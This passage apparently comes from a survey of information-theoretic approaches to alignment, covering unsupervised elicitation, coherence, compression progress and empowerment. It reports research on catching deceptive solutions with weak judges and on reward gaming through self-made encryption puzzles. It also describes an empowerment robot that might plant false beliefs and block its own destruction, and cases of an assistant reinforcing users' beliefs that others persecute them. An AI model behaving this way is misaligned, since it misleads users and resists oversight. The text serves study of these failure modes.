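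Wen and colleagues used poems to test ICM on an intention that the words did not express. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, created pairs in which only one poem contained the word "sun", and labeled that poem as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Nothing in the poems or the question connected quality with the sun.

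ICM can therefore recover a label's conventional meaning, but not a designer's stricter sense of "honest" unless she states it. She could state her definition in the prompt. Wen and colleagues expect people to write principles of this kind, but say people would still have to check whether the model interprets them as intended.

Simpler methods may do almost as well as ICM's full search. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM with several of them in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. In one, a model labels some examples, uses them as a guide for relabelling, and repeats. This method produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute, which suggests that ICM's results depend more on what the model learned in pretraining than on the details of the search.

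### Coherence as a description length

The success of these methods is puzzling because processing cannot create information about the right answers. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the information was already in the pretrained model. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ as

$$\chi=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 P(a_i\mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}),$$

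where $P$ is the probability the model gives to each answer after seeing the question and the earlier answers. ICM's sum is similar, but it predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. By the chain rule of probability, $\chi$ is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. With the pretrained model as the code, $-\chi$ is therefore the number of bits needed to write the answers down, so the most coherent answers have the shortest description.

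Qiu and colleagues give the example of someone choosing sauces for a burger and fries. She uses mayonnaise on both with a probability of 30%. The remaining 70% is split equally among four combinations: mustard or something else on the burger, with ketchup or something else on the fries. For the burger alone, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise (35% to 30%), and for the fries alone, ketchup is more likely by the same margin. But mustard with ketchup has a probability of only 17.5% and takes 2.51 bits to describe, while mayonnaise on both takes 1.74. Maximising coherence therefore selects mayonnaise on both, which choosing the likeliest sauce for each food separately would miss.

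The description lengths that failed to identify a person's goals were based on a programming language, whereas this one is based on a model trained on what people write, so a set of answers has a short description if it resembles what people say together. Qiu and colleagues also prove a theorem about learners that balance fitting some labelled examples against keeping the description of all their answers short under a chosen prior. One lower bound on such a learner's accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the distribution that generates the right answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest prior anyone can obtain in practice.

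The theorem applies only to extremely unlucky outcomes. Its guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$, and $\log_2(1/\delta)$ must be much larger than the number of bits needed to describe the answers. If the answers take 100 bits, $\delta$ must be far below $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$. If $\log_2(1/\delta)$ is 1,000, the largest correction in the bound is $\sqrt{2000/N}$, where $N$ is the number of labelled examples, so the theorem guarantees nothing until $N$ is well above a thousand. Qiu and colleagues warn that the method with the best lower bound may not perform best in typical cases, and they did not compare their method with other ways of keeping answers simple.

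The theorem also assumes labelled examples, which ICM doesn't have. Qiu and colleagues treat the pretraining text as those examples, because much of it consists of questions with answers and claims with reasons. The process as a whole is therefore not unsupervised, although the search for coherent answers is. They conjecture that maximising coherence alone can match learning from labels if the number of unlabelled questions is right, and they give an informal argument for this.

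### Whether coherent answers are true

Because the supervision comes from pretraining, it includes popular myths, and related myths may support one another. Qiu and colleagues reply that a pretrained model knows enough to make most consistent falsehoods improbable, since those falsehoods conflict with other things people have written. They acknowledge that this may not be enough to single out one set of answers, and leave the question open. Their reply is stronger for errors that contradict well-documented facts than for errors that most writers share.

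Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on mathematical solutions written by GPT-5, some honest and some deliberately wrong but convincing. The judge was a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, far too weak to check the mathematics. When it read the solutions separately, it gave higher probabilities to the deceptive ones. They then measured how much more probable several solutions to related problems became when the judge saw them together. The honest solutions scored higher on this measure, apparently because a false step in one solution is harder to reconcile with the other solutions than with the text around it.

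From this, they infer that a deceiver who made its claims plausible across many related contexts would in effect be telling the truth. That goes too far, since a novelist can keep an invented world consistent and a skilled liar can keep an alibi consistent. They acknowledge that they produced their deceptive solutions by prompting a model, and that a model trained to deceive might not show the same signs.

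In another experiment, the researchers maximised coherence by repeatedly replacing a small model's answers to 100 maths problems with new ones, using its other answers as a guide. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. In a typical run it peaked at about 46% around the twentieth round and then fell, but identifying the best round requires knowing the correct answers. In preliminary runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern that was coherent but wrong, so the researchers drew half of the new answers using the original context. As with SAMI, too much optimisation was harmful, and the harm could not be detected from the score.

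### Three conditions that the benchmarks lacked

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. In those benchmarks, truth is the most salient feature, true and false claims are about equally common, and every question has an answer the model can find. They built data sets that lacked each of these properties and tested CCS, PCA and the simpler relabelling method that resembles ICM. They also tested a probe trained with labels on the easy task of saying whether one number is larger than another.

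**Salient features other than truth.** Canavan and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, with an irrelevant feature added to one of the two at random. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and rewriting the solution in another tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that a professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

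They then used politicians' statements, each with one label for accuracy and another for political leaning. Every method labelled the statements mostly by politics when the question was whether a statement was left-wing, and nearly every method still did so when the question was whether it was factually correct. Similarly, with comments on news sites, most methods detected toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when the question was about sexual explicitness. The designer cannot rely on the wording of her question to select the concept if another is more salient to the model.

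The designer does not know in advance how many of her examples are honest. If nearly all of them are, the averaging step in CCS can remove the difference between true and false texts that she is looking for. For example, if every claim is true, then every text that ends in "Yes" is true and every text that ends in "No" is false, so subtracting the average of each group removes truth along with the final word. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse on maths problems when every training solution was correct. But they did as well as usual, or better, when every training solution was wrong, which this explanation does not predict.

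Canavan and colleagues ran a more realistic test on sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malicious software. They measured how often each method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing would score 50%. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 75%. The probe that had learned only to compare numbers scored 87% with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters, but 67% with the smaller model. So labels from an unrelated task can be more useful than thousands of unlabelled examples of the target task, at least in a large enough model.

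**Questions without an answer.** The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the maths solutions extreme scores and the opinions middling ones. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in all the scores came from variation among the maths scores. This figure approaches 100% for a good method and is 50% if both kinds of claim have the same distribution of scores. Every method without labels for these claims stayed below 60%, which means it was nearly as confident about the opinions as about the maths solutions, although some methods separated right from wrong maths solutions well. The test is artificial because it mixes two very different subjects, and CCS failed partly because it separated the subjects from each other instead of separating true claims from false ones.

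These tests did not include ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model, so they do not show how much worse the Claude assistant's training would have been. But the sun poems show that ICM also depends on salience.

### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried combining the two sources of guidance by training a probe to satisfy the CCS loss on the hard task and match the labels on the easy one. The unlabelled examples should show which concepts are salient in the hard task, and the easy labels should rule out those unrelated to truth.

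They also tried combining many probes, assuming that at least one would represent truth even if the most salient one did not. Some ensembles used 128 or 256 random directions, and others used the same number of principal components. One version took a vote, reversing any probe that disagreed with the running majority on more than half the examples. Another gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy task.

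Both remedies sometimes helped, but no method did well on all three challenges. On the politicians' statements, only ensembles of principal components followed accuracy more than politics when the prompt asked about accuracy. The researchers also tried an earlier fix for CCS from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which groups similar examples and subtracts each group's average. It made little difference when the distraction was a professor's opinion.

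Even these scores rely partly on labels. For the probes trained without labels, Canavan and colleagues chose the sign that scored better against the correct answers, as Burns and colleagues had done. A designer could choose the sign using a few claims she could check. If a probe is right on either 75% or 25% of claims, comparing its answers with 15 checked claims would give her the correct sign in about 98% of cases.

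She could not use those claims to determine whether the probe represents the truth or a well-informed person's opinion, since the two usually differ only on questions that nobody can check. Canavan and colleagues warn that an unsupervised method could fail unnoticed on such questions, for example when it is used to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss.

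## Compression progress and empowerment as goals for an agent

Methods that replace human labels still need someone to describe the task, if only in one sentence. Two other proposals need no description of the task or of what people want. They give an agent an information measure to maximise as it acts. One rewards the agent for learning to compress what it observes, and the other rewards it for giving a person more control over what happens next.

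### Rewarding the bits a learner saves

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores everything it has observed and done, and keeps improving a program that compresses this record. If the program needs $C_t(h)$ bits for the record $h$ at time $t$, the agent's reward is the number of bits the latest improvement saves:

$$r_t = C_{t-1}(h) - C_t(h).$$

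Suppose an agent needs 10,000 bits to encode a recording of birdsong. It then notices a repeated phrase, which lets it encode the recording in 7,000 bits, so it receives a reward of 3,000. It receives no reward for listening again unless it finds another pattern.

Simpler rewards are easier to exploit. An agent rewarded for predictable observations could sit in a dark room, and one rewarded for surprising observations could watch static on a screen. Neither behavior produces much compression progress, because the agent compresses darkness almost at once and never learns to compress static. Epiplexity is low in both cases for the same reason.

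Schmidhuber uses this reward to explain curiosity, beauty and science. He argues that among comparable things, the most beautiful to an observer is the one that takes the fewest bits to encode, given what the observer already knows. A face close to the average of familiar faces is beautiful in this sense because the observer only has to record how it differs from that average. Interest is the rate at which something becomes more compressible, so even a beautiful thing gets dull once the observer has nothing left to learn about it. A scientific discovery is an unusually large improvement in compression. Newton's law of gravity is short and shortens the record of every falling apple, and Einstein's theory saved more bits by explaining observations that Newton's could not. These examples are suggestive, but they are not measurements of what people find beautiful or interesting.

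### A device that reveals its own key

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recounts that Schmidhuber proposed compression progress in a 2009 talk as the best and most moral goal for an AI. Yudkowsky says he replied from the audience that such an agent could make more compression progress than it would from science by building devices that encrypt very simple data with random keys and then show it the keys. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) argues more generally against expecting a simple goal to make a powerful AI beneficial.

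For example, suppose a device encrypts a million zeros with a random 256-bit key. To an agent without the key, the output looks like coin tosses and takes a million bits to store. The device then displays the key, which brings the record to 1,000,256 bits, but the agent can now replace the encrypted part with a program that regenerates it from the key. If that program takes 5,000 bits, the record shrinks to 5,256 bits and the agent earns a reward of 995,000. When the device repeats this with a new key, the agent already has the program, so it earns almost the full million. By comparison, Kepler's laws saved about 120,000 bits in the invented planetary catalogue, and an agent can discover them only once.

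The trick depends on limited computing power. An agent with unlimited time could try all $2^{256}$ keys, so the zeros would never have looked random and the key would save no bits. But real agents are limited, and Schmidhuber's theory is explicitly about limited observers. Less computing power makes the trick easier, since a shorter key is enough to hide the zeros.

One could also penalize the agent for the resources it uses. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) proposes a reward for learning progress minus penalties for observation, action, computation and memory. A penalty for each bit observed doesn't make studying planets more rewarding than studying encrypted zeros, because an agent that can always store data uncompressed never saves more than one bit per bit observed, and compressing the zeros saves almost that much. Decrypting them also probably takes fewer resources than running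 an observatory. Csaky scores each improvement on observations that come after it, so decoding an old record brings no reward, but the agent could get round this by learning the key just before the device starts its output.

Another reply is to exclude data the agent has arranged for itself. This fits badly with Schmidhuber's theory, which is supposed to cover artists, who create the patterns they enjoy, and scientists, who set up their own experiments. A rule that allowed laboratories but not encrypting devices would have to specify which data are worth understanding. Someone would then have to describe what matters, which the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

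The counterexample applies to an agent that has no other goal and is capable enough to find the trick. Schmidhuber also recommends adding compression progress to external rewards, to keep an agent exploring when those rewards are rare. It may work well in that role, but the external reward then has to capture the designer's intention.

### Counting what a person can bring about

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce between those actions and the state they lead to:

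$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $A$ is a sequence of actions and $S'$ is the state after the last of them. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of different states the agent can reach.

An assistant can try to raise a person's empowerment instead of its own. Suppose a woman can reach any of the four cells of a room in the time allowed, which gives her $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of empowerment. The assistant opens a door to four more cells that she can also reach in that time, and she now has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The assistant gets the same credit whether she was trying to get out or had shut the door to keep a toddler away from the stairs.

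Relabelling is a problem here too. A lift that serves eight floors gives its passenger 3 bits of empowerment whether each button leads to the floor it names or someone has scrambled the wiring. An assistant that lied about which button does what would not reduce the passenger's empowerment.

The advantage is that the assistant doesn't need to work out what the person wants. Many combinations of goals and biases fit the same behaviour, so an assistant that has to infer the person's goals may get them wrong, and acting on a wrong guess can be worse than doing nothing.

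### Assistance without guessing the goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) compared the two approaches in a simulated grid, where four blocks surrounded a person too weak to move them. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. Each condition had 100 trials with random goals.

| How the assistant chose its moves | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
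|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred the goal from two wrong candidates | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from all possible cells | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raised the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When inference failed, the assistant had put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence. Raising empowerment avoided this failure but took longer, so it was the better choice only when the assistant had a poor list of possible goals.

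Du and colleagues also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. With a copilot trained on the game's ordinary rewards, people landed successfully 17% of the time. With one that also received a bonus for empowerment, they succeeded 33% of the time, apparently because it kept the craft stable. The bonus was a rough substitute for empowerment, based on how widely the craft's final positions varied across ten random simulated flights. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing, since a craft can reach more places from the air than after it has landed.

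*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses "effective empowerment", the mutual information between the actions a person actually takes and later states. This is easier to estimate than the maximum over everything the person could do. However, *Active Inference* (2026) notes that an agent that loves cheese and always goes for it would have zero actual empowerment, because its actions never vary.

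Myers and colleagues trained assistants to play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a model trained to imitate human players. The table shows the average rewards in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the partner's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
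| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment did best in all three kitchens, but the alternatives were weak. In two of the kitchens, an assistant acting at random matched or clearly beat the one that inferred rewards.

They also prove that, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}.$$

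$\mathcal{E}$ is the person's effective empowerment, $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses better actions over worse ones, and $\mathcal{J}$ is her reward averaged over goals spread evenly across all possible states. The proof assumes that she could eventually reach any state. Real goals are far more concentrated. No cook would want most of the possible arrangements of a kitchen, but the theorem counts the ability to produce them as much as the ability to produce useful ones.

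### A coding assistant that stops early

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied effective empowerment to language models that suggest code. Their assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the decisions to the programmer. From existing programs, they selected the longest continuation that a language model $\hat\pi$ found sufficiently likely, and trained the assistant to suggest it:

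$$i^*=\max\{\,i : -\log_2\hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}\mid \text{text so far})<\eta\,\}.$$

If $\eta$ is 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability above about 80%. After `import numpy`, for example, the model might give `as np` a probability of 95% and any particular next line only 5%. The assistant would then learn to suggest `as np` and stop.

The method relates to empowerment because the mutual information between the programmer's next token and the later program cannot exceed the entropy of that token. Predictable tokens therefore give her little influence over the program, and she loses little by letting the assistant write them. Some unpredictable tokens also give her little influence, since an arbitrary variable name can be hard to predict without affecting what the program does. The method also relies on a pretrained model to estimate which tokens are predictable,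 so it uses a great deal of information about what programmers usually intend. If most programmers would make a certain mistake at a given point in the code, the assistant may make it for her.

Google's Gemma 3 simulated a programmer working on 554 competitive programming problems. Assistants trained with the new method raised its success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on ordinary continuations. Gemma 3 had also generated the training programs, but the method still produced more correct programs than the baselines when a Llama model simulated the programmer.

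Eighteen people then tried both the trained assistant, with $\eta$ raised to 4, and an untrained version of the same model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the untrained model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from the trained assistant. But the trained assistant's suggestions were about half as long, and it made only about 208 per person, compared with 333, so people accepted roughly 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the untrained model's. The study shows that people liked an assistant that interrupted less and stopped sooner, but it doesn't show that empowerment is the best way to decide when to stop.

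### Options that nobody wants

None of these tests gave the assistant a way to create large numbers of useless options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a constructed case that does. A person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can either help her reach any of the goals or give her a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. With the board, she can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits. With real help, she can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises her empowerment therefore gives her the switches.

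Adding her goal to the formula doesn't solve the problem if the formula still uses only mutual information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider rewarding the robot for the information that events reveal about which goal she is pursuing. With two equally likely goals, a device that gives her what she wants 90% of the time and otherwise visibly fails scores 0.9 bits. A device that gives her the other thing 90% of the time and otherwise visibly fails also scores 0.9 bits, although she never gets what she wants. They prove a guarantee in only one direction: if people can reliably attain their goals, events will reveal those goals.

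Some goals also require giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that kept as many of the parents' options open as possible would discourage them from having the child. It might also oppose signing a lease or keeping a promise.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace empowerment with a measure based on goals. For each goal $g$ on a list, $C_g$ is roughly the probability that a person would attain it if she tried, reduced for delay. Her power is

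$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where a larger $\zeta$ gives more weight to goals she can attain reliably. The robot doesn't need to know which goal she has, but it does need a model of how people pursue goals, including the mistakes they make. In simple models, this changes its behaviour. An empowerment maximiser offers as many options as possible, whereas this robot offers fewer, because people choose badly from very long menus. If the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, then in one worked case the robot asks her to confirm once before acting.

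The designer's intention now enters through the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham require every possible state to belong to at least one goal, but several states can share a goal. If the list treats all the switch patterns as a single goal, the useless board gives the person 0 bits and real help gives her about 2.3, ignoring the reduction for delay. If each pattern is a separate goal, the board gives her 6 bits, because she can produce 64 patterns in three steps, and real help still gives her about 2.3. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, so the list would also depend on human text.

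Even a good list would not make the robot honest. Heitzig and Potham expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would make those people's goals harder to attain. In one of their models, the robot usually lets people pause it but prevents them from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) lists similar effects for a closely related objective and says it is unclear whether they are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase total human power. A designer who wants an honest assistant would consider the false beliefs undesirable.

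"Empowerment" can also mean that people form sound beliefs and act on their own values, which none of these formulas measures. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. In some conversations, Claude endorsed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, or wrote personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. These users may still have as many options as before. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, so training on approval could make the problem worse.

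### What happens to other people

Giving one person more control can take it from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in random five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help the user, then checked whether the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. Each figure is the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander's empowerment was lower.

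| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the game. In another, it left the bystander boxed into a corner because the user never needed to go there. Yang and colleagues count any loss, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect on bystanders might also score near 50%. The 96% is the clearest result. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treated the bystander as interference. The empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander moved at random, which gave the assistant less reason to freeze anyone. The lower figure may therefore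 depend on that assumption as well as on the objective.

The researchers also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's. In 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, the combined objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved less, and the researchers themselves chose to weight the two people equally.

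Heitzig and Potham weight people unequally on purpose. If person $h$ has power $I_h$, they measure the power of the whole group by

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

A larger $\xi$ better protects the people with the least power. With $\xi = 2$, no gain to three others who started with one bit each can justify taking away one person's last bit. With $\xi = 1$, large enough gains to two others can justify it. Someone has to choose $\xi$, and that choice is a judgement about fairness.
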